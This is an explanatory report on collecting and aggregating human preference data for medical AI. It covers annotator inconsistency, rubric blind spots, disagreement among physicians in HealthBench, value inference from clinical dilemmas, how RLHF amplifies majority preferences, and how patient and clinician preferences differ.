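Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, asked Dutch parents of newborns to choose between scenarios for vaccinating their child against hepatitis B. The scenarios differed in things such as what the parents knew about side effects and whether their friends were vaccinating. The researchers used the answers to predict whether each parent would accept the vaccine. They then offered it to parents who had agreed to a follow-up study, at a time when the Dutch programme gave it only to children at higher risk. The table compares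 the predictions with what 247 parents did.

| | DCE predicted refusal | DCE predicted acceptance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent refused | 6 | 33 | 39 |
| Parent accepted | 17 | 191 | 208 |
| Total | 23 | 224 | 247 |

The prediction was right for 197 parents, or 80%. But 84% of the parents accepted the vaccine, so predicting that everyone would accept would have been right more often. The DCE identified 6 of the 39 parents who refused. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.09, which was not statistically significantly different from zero.

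Lambooij and colleagues point out that so few parents refused that the study was a poor test of predicting refusals. The offer also came with extra information about the vaccine, so some parents may have changed their minds for good reasons.

Other studies also find that DCEs predict acceptance much better than refusal. A meta-analysis of six studies found a pooled sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 34%, meaning that the experiments correctly predicted the choices of 88% of the people who took up an option in real life, but only 34% of those who didn't. If 50 out of 100 people would really go for a screening test, a DCE with this accuracy would correctly predict that 44 of them would go, but it would also predict that 33 of the other 50 would. It would therefore lead a health service to expect 77 people instead of 50.

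The statistical model affects accuracy too. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) used six DCEs about flu vaccination or bowel cancer screening to test how complex a model must be to predict real choices. Esther de Bekker-Grob, one of the researchers, says in ISPOR's *Can Discrete Choice Experiment Technique Predict Real-World Healthcare Decisions?* (2019) that DCEs can predict these choices if the model at least allows for differences in what people want and in how consistently they choose. People's skill with numbers and their experience of the vaccine or test helped explain these differences.

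Overestimating how many people will say yes is a serious fault in a forecast, but it may matter less to a developer who only wants the relative weights. Even if people exaggerate their willingness to go to hospital, the 20-to-1 ratio in the triage example could still be right. Comparing predicted and actual uptake can't settle this, because it doesn't test the ratio directly.

Behaviour is also an imperfect standard, because a parent who values a vaccine may still miss the appointment if she can't get time off work.

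### Inconsistent ratings in RLHF data

RLHF usually gives developers less opportunity to notice inconsistency, because annotators rarely see the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks:

- **Time:** does an annotator give the same answer to the same item later? If not, she may have no real opinion.
- **Wording:** does she give the same answer when only the wording changes? If not, she may be constructing her preference from the wording.
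- **Order:** does she choose the same reply when the two swap places? If not, she may be taking a shortcut, such as choosing whatever she reads first.
- **Related items:** do her answers to different questions about the same value fit together?

They applied the first two to existing datasets that covered general topics, not medicine specifically. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, from 0 to 100.

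In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same annotator gave identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. One annotator scored a chatbot's "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences. For example, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. The researchers picked the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the split doesn't measure how common inconsistency is. The split also depends on how they interpreted each case.

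PluriHarms gives a better idea of how often wording changes people's ratings. It included three pairs of requests for the same thing in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

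Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistency affects the labels a developer would get. They measured each annotator's consistency by comparing how much the annotator's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random sets of requests. They simulated a developer who asks five annotators about each request and takes the majority view. For 18.6% of requests, filtering out the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the request was harmful. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so a developer who kept only them would probably get a stricter model.

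The 18.6% figure needs caution because this measure of inconsistency does not involve asking anyone the same question twice. An annotator who gives one privacy request a 20 and another an 80 may have noticed a real difference between them, while someone who rates nearly everything in the theme at 90 looks very consistent. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators seem stricter. In an appendix, the researchers report that 17 verdicts flipped when they used only the more consistent half of the annotators, and 11 flipped with only the less consistent half. Some of the flips may therefore come simply from asking a different group of people. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

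More than a fifth of the lymphoma physicians changed their answer to a repeated question about a disease they treat. Physicians who check facts in their own specialty may still be much more consistent than members of the public who judge harm, but a developer can't assume so.

### Does the noise average out?

A developer could reply that a few odd ratings don't matter, because errors cancel out over thousands of comparisons. This is true of random errors. Suppose 100 annotators compare the long and short knee replies. Sixty have a real preference, and they favour the short reply by 45 to 15. The other 40 have none, and what they do decides the result:

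| How the 40 without a preference choose | Votes for short reply | Votes for long reply | Reward gap in favour of short reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't vote | 45 | 15 | 1.1 |
| They toss a coin | 65 | 35 | 0.6 |
| They all pick the longer reply | 45 | 55 | −0.2 |

If the 40 annotators choose at random, the preference for the short reply looks weaker than it is, but the short reply still wins. If they all choose the long reply because it looks thorough, the long reply wins. Hiring 10,000 annotators with the same habit would produce the same result and make the developer more confident in it.

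Ghafouri and colleagues' data contain examples of both kinds of error. Two of the PluriHarms requests asked in different words how to find weaknesses in an app. The two ratings differed by more than 30 points for 22% of annotators, but some rated the first request higher and others the second, so the averages were almost the same (48 and 49). For the two reactor requests, 24% of annotators gave ratings that far apart, and the averages were 80 and 65. Averaging removed the effect of wording for the app requests but not for the reactor requests. A developer who had collected ratings for only one version of each could not have known which average to trust.

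Some reward models estimate how reliable each annotator is and give less weight to the unreliable ones. This helps with people who answer at random, but not with a bias that most annotators share, because those who agree with the majority will look the most reliable.

### Errors that rubrics miss

Rubrics can also cause systematic error, because they consistently miss mistakes that their authors did not foresee.

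*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks. A second model, without guidance from the rubric, then added one clinically relevant error to each answer and changed as little else as possible. In one answer about a child's ear infection, it replaced "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" with aspirin, which can cause the dangerous condition Reye's syndrome in children. The researchers graded both versions with the benchmark's own rubric.

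On HealthBench, the two versions got the same score in 58% of 1,921 pairs. The original scored higher in 31%, and the version with the error in 11%. Ties were more common on LiveMedBench (77%) and HealthBench Professional (89%). The Professional rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 on HealthBench, so there are fewer criteria that a mistake could violate.

To check whether the errors mattered, Farrow and colleagues showed 117 of the HealthBench pairs to 12 reviewers: five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. Each pair went to two reviewers, who said whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Reviewers said yes in 80% of the reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69% of the pairs. The last column of the table gives the share of yes answers for each type of error, based on 18 reviews per type.

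| Error added | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with error scored higher | Reviews saying it could change care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 73% | 24% | 4% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 61% | 34% | 6% | 94% |
| Unsuitable drug for this patient | 57% | 39% | 5% | 94% |
| Too much urgency | 47% | 42% | 12% | 72% |
| Missing step or warning | 34% | 56% | 11% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31% | 56% | 13% | 78% |
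| Overgeneralised claim | 20% | 70% | 10% | 67% |
| Wrong dose | 20% | 69% | 12% | 100% |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 19% | 67% | 14% | 72% |
| Invented evidence | 19% | 66% | 16% | 50% |
| Overconfidence | 18% | 73% | 10% | 67% |
| Wrong threshold, such as a blood pressure target | 16% | 72% | 12% | 100% |

A thirteenth type, failing to ask for necessary information, produced only six pairs on HealthBench, too few to interpret.

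Every reviewer who saw a wrong dose or threshold thought it could change the patient's care, yet the rubrics lowered the score for no more than a fifth of these errors. They were most reliable at penalizing answers that told someone with an urgent problem to wait. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will naturally include a criterion about seeking help, but can't list every wrong number a model might produce. A general criterion such as "is medically accurate" covers them all in principle, but it works only if the grader model can detect the mistake unaided.

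The planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than models' own errors, so these percentages don't show how many real errors go undetected. The researchers also didn't verify that the original answers were free of mistakes. But the result is worrying for developers who use rubric scores as rewards. If an answer with the wrong dose scores as well as one with the right dose, training on those scores won't discourage the wrong dose.

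Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to add a criterion for each type of error, which caught 91% of the invented evidence but also flagged real studies as fake, especially those too recent for the grader to recognize. The other was to search the web for evidence on each claim in an answer. Among 380 pairs that the rubric had scored as ties, the search caught about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, but nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

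### When a better score doesn't win over clinicians

Clinicians may also dislike answers that score higher. In *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) trained a small medical model on more than 8,000 records from a hospital in Sichuan, China. The model had to diagnose each patient and recommend a type of fertility treatment, a protocol for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose of hormones.

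One version learned by imitating texts that gave each decision and the reasoning behind it. The researchers then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the hospital's recorded decisions. This raised its accuracy at choosing the type of treatment from 73.8% to 76.5%, but its average accuracy across the three main categories rose only from 76.7% to 77.1%.

Specialists then compared three plans for each of 100 patients without knowing the source of each. They preferred the imitation model's plan 51% of the time, the reinforcement-trained model's 26%, and the hospital's original plan 23%. They also rated the imitation model slightly higher for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08 out of 5) and for the feasibility of its treatment plans (4.21 against 4.09). They saw no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy. The imitation model's reasoning more often contained irrelevant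 or made-up content (18.6% of answers against 15.0%).

Liu and colleagues suggest that the explanations got worse during training because the reward covered only the final decisions. This is plausible, but they did not test it by also rewarding good explanations. The gain in average accuracy was very small, so it's not surprising that the specialists voted based on other qualities. Because the reward came from hospital records, the study provides little evidence about rewards based on human ratings.

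The study doesn't establish which measure is closer to good care. In most cases, the specialists rejected the hospital's plan, even though it was the answer key for the accuracy scores. They may have spotted better treatments or been persuaded by fuller explanations. Telling which would require data on patients' outcomes, such as how many had a baby and how many had serious side effects from the hormones. It would also require patients' own views on how much risk a better chance of a baby is worth.

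### Checks that medical annotation could borrow

Developers could add the economists' checks to medical annotation without changing the rest of the process. The table gives four of them.

| Check | Example | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated item | The same two knee replies appear again in a later session | Answers with no stable preference behind them | Steady habits, such as always choosing the longer reply |
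| Dominance test | A sound reply appears next to a copy with ten times the right dose | Inattention, or too little knowledge to spot the error | Whether the annotator has weighed benefits against harms |
| Reworded item | One version says 90% survive the operation, the other that 10% die | Framing effects | Biases that affect both versions equally |
| "No preference" option | The annotator can decline to pick between two replies about storing insulin | Non-attitudes that a forced choice would hide | People who click on an answer anyway |

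Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. Each annotator needs about 15 to 20 repeats for an individual consistency score to be informative. They estimate that the repeats would add 5% to 10% to the work.

Farrow and colleagues' method of planting errors would be a convenient way to make dominance tests. The planted error has to be one the annotator can be expected to recognise, since a test that depends on a fact only a pharmacist would know doesn't measure other annotators' attention.

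The right response to a failed check depends on the check. It makes sense to drop a physician who repeatedly prefers the tenfold dose. But if many annotators change their answer when "90% survive" becomes "10% die", dropping them all wouldn't help, because the problem is the question. The developer could show both figures together, or ask the question both ways and treat the preference as uncertain if the answers differ.

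Even economists rarely offer a "no preference" option in their experiments. Of the 34 experiments that Merlo and colleagues reviewed, 25 forced people to choose one of the options, and only three let them say they were undecided. Developers could give medical annotators two separate buttons, one for "equally good" and one for "I can't judge". They could then record a tie when an orthopaedic surgeon finds two replies about knees equally sound, and ask someone else when a dermatologist doesn't know enough about knees to compare them.

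None of these four checks would reveal that two annotators understand a question differently, such as when one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators about how they reach their judgements, and replacing broad words like "helpful" with narrower ones.

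## What should developers do when doctors disagree?

Even doctors who read carefully and answer consistently disagree with each other, and how often they do depends on the task. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed with each other's scores 67% of the time on one set of diagnostic cases and 95% on a set of cases about managing patients. Developers usually turn conflicting judgements into training data by taking a majority vote or an average, which treats every disagreement as if it had the same cause.

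### Four causes of disagreement

Suppose a user asks about a painful knee and the assistant suggests two weeks of ibuprofen. One doctor marks the reply as safe and another marks it as unsafe. Here are four possible explanations:

| Cause | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The first doctor overlooked that the user takes warfarin, which makes ibuprofen much more likely to cause bleeding | Correct the mistaken judgement |
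| Missing information | The user gave no age or medical history. One doctor pictured a healthy 30-year-old, the other a 75-year-old with kidney disease | Add the information, or grade whether the assistant asks for it |
| Unclear criteria | One doctor took "safe" to mean free of serious danger, the other took it to mean that the reply lists every important warning | Rewrite the criterion |
| Different values | Both doctors know there is a small risk of a stomach bleed, but only one thinks the pain relief is worth it | Keep both views, and decide whose values should count |

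*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) makes a similar distinction between noise and signal. Mistakes and vague instructions produce noise, which a developer should fix. When people have to draw on their own beliefs and experience, their disagreement is a signal worth recording. A developer who takes a majority vote on a question of values discards a reasonable view. Preserving an error as if it were this kind of disagreement is also harmful, because it teaches the assistant to treat a factual question, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, as a matter of opinion.

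The cause of a disagreement is often hard to identify from the labels alone. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists labelled 50 cases from a safety test for AI systems that advise molecular tumour boards, the meetings where specialists match cancer treatments to a tumour's genetics. One oncologist matched the test's own labels on all 50 cases, the other on 34. Nine of the second oncologist's 16 disagreements with the test were on the ten cases it labelled "insufficient information". The paper suggests that one oncologist may have applied the written definitions strictly while the other judged by preferred practice, though differences in clinical judgement may also have contributed. Asking both to label the cases again with a clearer definition would help distinguish these explanations.

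Three psychiatrists disagreed more deeply in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study by Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026). The psychiatrists used a shared rubric to score 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health on eight aspects of safety and quality. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum for acceptable agreement. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, the topics where consistent judgments are most important. In interviews, one psychiatrist described an approach centred on safety, another on keeping the person engaged, and the third on the person's culture.

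Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores erases the reasoning behind them. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, although neither thinks the reply is mediocre. But some of this disagreement could be factual. Data on outcomes could, in principle, show whether a firm instruction to call a crisis line makes a suicidal person more likely to get help. The study included only three psychiatrists, too few to show how common each approach is.

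### What the HealthBench disagreements show

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest analysis of disagreement among physicians who grade medical AI. It covers 60,896 HealthBench judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether a particular answer meets a particular criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 combinations of answer and criterion.

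Borgohain and Mariathas first asked why some judgements are "met" and others "not met". The identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation, the criterion for 15.8%, and the individual case for the remaining 81.8%.

The 2.4% means that physicians hardly differ in how strict they are on average, but they could still have very different views. Suppose one doctor fails answers that sound alarmist and another fails answers that sound complacent. If each fails 23% of all answers, they are equally strict, and their disagreements all count toward the 81.8%. The yes-or-no format may also hide differences. The three psychiatrists gave scores from 1 to 5 and differed consistently, by as much as 1.69 points.

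The 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and differences in answer quality that both physicians recognise, because the statistical model has no separate term for the latter. A rough calculation from the published figures can separate the two. When one physician marks a case 1 and the other marks it 0, the variance between their marks is 0.5. This happens in 22.5% of cases, so the average variance within a case is about 0.11, compared with a total of 0.18. Disagreement about the same case therefore makes up roughly 60% of all the variation, and differences in quality that both physicians recognise make up about another 20%.

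Because 94.1% of the cases have exactly two graders, a developer usually can't tell from a disagreement which doctor holds the unusual view or how divided the profession is. Two doctors picked at random will disagree 18% of the time about an answer that 90% of doctors would pass, and 48% of the time about one that 60% would pass, so a single split could come from either kind of answer.

No physician graded the same case twice, so the data also can't show whether a grade reflects a firm opinion or a passing lapse. Lapses could be common. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had classed as borderline and classed them the same way only 53% of the time.

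The analysis is more informative about missing context. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the HealthBench conversations by type of uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare 8,526 cases:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only true medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

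Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while true medical ambiguity barely changed them (a factor of 1.01). This is surprising because one would expect doctors to disagree most where medicine has no settled answer.

The likely explanation is that these doctors were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not deciding how to treat a patient. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can easily agree that an answer describes the evidence as mixed, so the result doesn't show that doctors agree about hard medical choices. The conversations with missing context may also have had criteria that are harder to judge, such as whether the assistant asked for the right details, which would explain part of the gap.

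### Inferring values from choices

Finding out how doctors' values differ requires cases where the facts are fixed and the options serve different values. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* introduces VALUEPRISM, a set of 50 such cases. Each has two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Twenty-five US physicians chose one option in each case, and 12 language models responded to every case ten times.

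The researchers infer values much as economists infer weights in a discrete choice experiment. They tag each option as promoting (+1), violating (−1) or not affecting (0) each of four values: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. The decision-makers don't see these tags. The researchers then fit a logit model to find the weights that best explain the choices.

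Suppose, with invented tags, that holding the patient violates autonomy and promotes nonmaleficence, while discharge promotes autonomy and is neutral on the rest. Subtracting the tags for discharge from the tags for the hold gives −2 for autonomy and +1 for nonmaleficence, so:

log-odds of choosing the hold = −2 × *w*(autonomy) + 1 × *w*(nonmaleficence)

A doctor with weights of 0.5 and 0.4 has log-odds of −0.6 and would choose the hold 35% of the time. If the weight on autonomy fell to 0.1, the doctor would choose it 55% of the time. Developers can learn little about a doctor's weights from one choice, but they can narrow them down with 50 choices that involve different trade-offs.

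Finally, the researchers convert the four weights into shares that add up to 100%. Their formula exaggerates differences, so a weight 0.4 higher than another gets a share about 4.6 times as large. They chose how much to exaggerate the differences by testing the formula on simulated decision-makers whose values they knew. The shares are therefore more useful for comparing decision-makers than as standalone measurements.

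The physicians disagreed a great deal. Their kappa was 0.244, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The researchers designed the cases to put values in conflict, so these results don't show that doctors agree this little in everyday practice.

Each model, by contrast, nearly always gave the same answer to the same case. In 82% of cases, the typical model answered the same way at least nine times out of ten. Models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians (the average correlation was −0.005). Their answers also depended on more than wording, since in tests on three of the models, paraphrasing a case changed under 9% of decisions, while reversing its ethical content changed 23%.

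Most of the models had priorities within the range of the individual physicians, but OpenAI's GPT 5.2, xAI's Grok 4, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro did not. These four gave autonomy a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group.

Those figures depend on who the physicians were and on how the researchers tagged the options. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, who each gave about an hour. When eight physicians tagged the cases again, they agreed with the original tags 70% of the time. With the new tags, the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models, and only two models kept the same order for all four values. The comparison with the physician panel changed less, and GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still the furthest from it. It is therefore safer to conclude that these three models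 differ from this panel than to say what any model values most.

A model's consistency matters even if its priorities resemble a typical doctor's. A patient who dislikes one doctor's advice can see another, who may weigh things differently, but millions of people who ask the same model about the same dilemma will almost all get the same recommendation.

### How training turns 60% into 98%

Standard training can make a model consistently favor the majority's answer even if the developer records every doctor's vote. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves that both RLHF and DPO exaggerate majority preferences.

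Suppose 60% of doctors prefer reply A, which recommends exercise for a bad knee, and 40% prefer reply B, which recommends surgery. The Bradley-Terry formula reproduces those shares when the gap between the two rewards is:

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

So far the reward model represents the doctors accurately. The distortion comes in the next step, when the developer trains the language model on those rewards. If β is again the strength of the penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, the model that best balances reward and penalty has these odds of writing A instead of B:

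odds after training = odds before training × exp( reward gap / β )

If the model was equally likely to write either reply at the start and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The model writes A about 98% of the time. Even a tiny majority grows:

| Doctors who prefer A | Reward gap | Trained model writes A |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
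| 80% | 1.39 | 99.9999% |

The 98% depends on several assumptions. If the model wrote B 99 times out of 100 before training, it would write A only 37% of the time afterwards. The weaker the penalty, the more extreme the result. With β at 1, the model would keep the 60-40 split, but Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically use values between 0.01 and 0.1. The calculation also assumes that the reward model has learned the split exactly and that training continues until the model reaches the best balance, though developers may stop earlier.

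The calculation also allows only two replies. A real model could write a third that explains both options, and training would favour it if doctors preferred it to the other two.

Taking a majority vote before training makes the effect stronger. If the developer asks three doctors about each of many similar questions and keeps only the majority's choice, A will win on about 65% of the questions. The reward gap then rises to 0.61, and the trained model writes A 99.8% of the time.

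Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into one part that keeps the model close to its original behaviour and another that rewards variety. At one setting, the model's answers match the 60-40 split. In their experiments, quality dropped at that setting, and a setting between it and standard training worked best. They suggest that much of the disagreement in their data was random error, in which case exaggerating the majority view filters out mistakes. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposes a related correction and says a model needs to match people's preferences only on questions with no single correct answer.

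Even on those questions, a 60-40 split in the model's answers is an odd goal for a medical assistant. Two people with the same knee problem and the same wishes could get opposite advice by chance. Few people would choose this, although it already happens when patients see different doctors.

### Repairing the question

Adding missing context is the least contentious remedy, because it can end a disagreement without overruling anyone. Physicians disagreed on about 19% of the 8,526 labelled cases in HealthBench. If better information lowered the disagreement rate for cases with missing context to the 13.2% seen in clear cases, the overall rate would fall to about 13%, a cut of nearly a third. This estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that missing context caused the whole difference. Borgohain and Mariathas emphasise that their uncertainty labels explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.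 The labels are therefore poor at predicting which cases will divide doctors, but adding context could still be worthwhile if it lowers the rate across thousands of cases.

The main argument against adding context to training questions is that real users leave things out. If a developer adds an age, a list of drugs and a kidney test result to every question, the assistant will never need to ask for them during training. It would be better to leave some questions incomplete and have doctors judge whether the assistant asks for the detail that would change its advice.

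Clearer criteria probably help less, at least for a benchmark that was already carefully drafted. Which criterion the HealthBench physicians were applying explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. They disagreed slightly more on criteria that required judgement than on those that required checking facts or steps. Rewriting should help more when the instructions can be read in two ways, as they may have been by the two oncologists.

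### Settling on one answer

When doctors still disagree after seeing the full facts, the developer can decide by majority vote. *Med-RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models, used three general practitioners and settled uncertain cases this way, describing it as standard practice in medical annotation. Voting works well when doctors make mistakes independently. If each of three doctors spots a wrong dose 80% of the time, the majority will spot it about 90% of the time.

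Adding another physician's vote usually produces a result, but it tends to do so whether or not that physician is right. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), one more physician's rating settled 2,537 of the 2,770 previously unresolved answers.

A majority vote fails when most of the voters share a weakness. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes primary care clinicians whom an AI system advises to start a patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about 26%. Suppose 35 out of 50 decline because they have never started a patient on it and don't trust themselves to. A system that learns from the majority will count their refusals as evidence against the drug and stop recommending it.

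Majority votes can also make comparisons between AI systems unreliable. In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) found that majority-vote rankings became less stable as annotators differed more in reliability, so the winner depended partly on who did the rating. Their method instead estimates the kinds of mistakes each annotator tends to make and accounts for them when scoring each system.

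A second approach is adjudication, in which a senior expert reviews each dispute. Its advantage is that someone examines why the doctors disagreed. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist went back to the patient's records when two annotators gave different answers, and sorted the disputes into five categories, including slips that would not change a clinical decision and conflicting conclusions that would lead to different care. With such a record, a developer can tell which disputes deserve more attention. Adjudication works best when there is a right answer to find, as with medical calculator questions. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), physicians recomputed 50 answers to such questions, chosen from those where the original and a newer label differed most.

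When a question has no clear answer, adjudication replaces several opinions with one. In *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five emergency physicians rated how urgently the person in each of 667 health cases needed care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. They were clearly divided on 217 cases. A reviewing physician agreed with the panel's median rating in six of 20 of the most divided cases. The reviewer agreed with GPT-5.4, which was given all five ratings before it decided, in ten of the 20. A different reviewer might well have agreed in different cases. Developers can check how much the outcome depends on the adjudicator by sending some disputes to two adjudicators, as *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) did in a study of errors in medical text.

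A third approach is to give more weight to doctors with more expertise. Singh and colleagues do this by multiplying the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number, *k*, that rises with the clinician's skill in the relevant field. If A is truly better by one point, the formula gives an experienced clinician with *k* at 2 an 88% chance of choosing A, and a novice with *k* at 0.2 only a 55% chance. The novice's choices are therefore weak evidence about which option is better, so they barely change the rewards. In the heart failure example, the system would treat the 35 refusals as evidence that clinicians need training, not that the drug is bad.

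This is attractive for medical facts, but the developer has to measure skill somehow. Singh and colleagues, at the company Altitude, have not yet published tests of their method. Agreement with the AI's advice is a poor measure of skill, because someone who accepts 95% of recommendations may not be reading them. Removing unusually strict or lenient graders does little to reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the seven most extreme physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They also found no sign that physicians disagreed less within their own specialty, though they had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded.

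Weighting doctors' opinions by expertise gives more influence to their values as well as their factual judgments. A cardiologist's opinion would count for more both on how often a drug causes bleeding and on how much a bleed matters compared with a stroke.

### Keeping more than one view

A developer who thinks both sides of a dispute are reasonable can train a reward model to represent the disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two kinds of methods. One uses information about the annotators to learn separate rewards for different people or groups. The other gives each answer a range of rewards instead of a single number, with a wide range for answers people disagree about.

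In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two general datasets in which several annotators had compared the same replies. They found real splits in 39% and 24% of the comparisons, mostly over matters such as length, format or an ambiguous request. Ordinary reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when annotators were split as when they agreed, even when trained on every individual vote. Models that predict a range of rewards for each reply were better at telling the two situations apart, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find the medical questions that need a more careful answer.

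The best argument against these methods in medicine is that they need a lot of data and may learn the wrong thing from it. A choice between two answers depends on the gap between their rewards relative to the spread. Doubling both leaves the choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how wide the spread is. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling* addresses this by adding rough quality labels. Two graders per case, as in most of HealthBench, are also far too few to show whether doctors are split 60-40 or 90-10. A model that reproduces every disagreement will also reproduce doctors' errors. If one doctor in ten overlooks the warfarin, developers should correct the data rather than treat the oversight as a minority opinion.

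Developers who represent disagreement in a reward model must still decide what the assistant should say to a patient. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which tries to make AI systems reflect a range of reasonable views, distinguish three goals. An assistant can present the range of views (Overton pluralism), give each answer as often as people hold it (distributional pluralism), or adopt a particular view on request (steerable pluralism). *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions that involve values, found evidence that existing techniques may not represent people's views well. *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) reports progress on all three goals with a system that simulates people with different perspectives. Simulated perspectives are easy to produce, but they may not match what real doctors or patients think.

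Presenting the options is the most natural of the three approaches for a single conversation. If good doctors are split between exercise and surgery because their values differ, the patient can choose between them only if the assistant mentions both. Presenting both also avoids giving identical patients opposite advice at random.

In the VALUEPRISM dilemmas, current models' explanations already mentioned an average of 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides equally, but the models recommended the same option almost every time. A rubric that rewards answers for mentioning both sides would therefore do little to change their advice. To change it, the rubric would have to check whether an answer describes each option well enough for a patient to prefer it, and whether it says what kind of patient would.

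Presenting options can do harm when time matters. Linzmayer and colleagues compared the urgency level that models chose from a list with the urgency conveyed in their ordinary replies. When the two differed, the ordinary reply was less urgent 91% of the time. In emergencies, models often opened with a mild suggestion, such as contacting a doctor, and only later listed the signs that mean someone should go to hospital. Training an assistant to present every reasonable view could easily make this worse. Someone with chest pain who reads that doctors disagree may decide to wait until morning. If doctors disagree about whether a patient should go to hospital tonight, the assistant should open with one clear instruction and only then give the reasons for waiting.

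## Do patients and clinicians want different things, and whose judgement should count?

Developers mostly ask doctors to judge medical answers, which matters mainly if patients and doctors want different things. Researchers have compared the two groups by offering both the same hypothetical treatments and, more recently, by showing both the same AI answers. The treatment studies have much larger samples.

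### Choosing between treatments

Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, reviewed 37 studies that asked physicians and patients the same kinds of questions. They conclude that patients care more about the benefits of treatment and about practicalities such as how often they take a drug, while physicians care more about side effects.

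The evidence for that conclusion is weakest for health benefits. When patients and physicians in the choice experiments ranked a side effect differently, physicians ranked it higher in 25 of 38 cases. When they disagreed about practical features, patients ranked them higher in 11 of 16 cases. For health benefits, patients ranked them higher in only 11 of 20, which is close to an even split.

Some of the simpler surveys in the review are more revealing. One asked 175 US physicians and 456 breast cancer patients how much extra life would make six months of chemotherapy worthwhile. Another asked 37 physicians and 92 lung cancer patients in Italy about maintenance therapy, which continues treatment to keep the cancer under control. The table shows how many in each group would accept treatment.

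| Extra life | Chemotherapy: physicians | Chemotherapy: patients | Maintenance: physicians | Maintenance: patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 42% | 14% | 46% |
| 2 months | 37% | 57% | not asked | not asked |
| 3 months | not asked | not asked | 62% | 61% |
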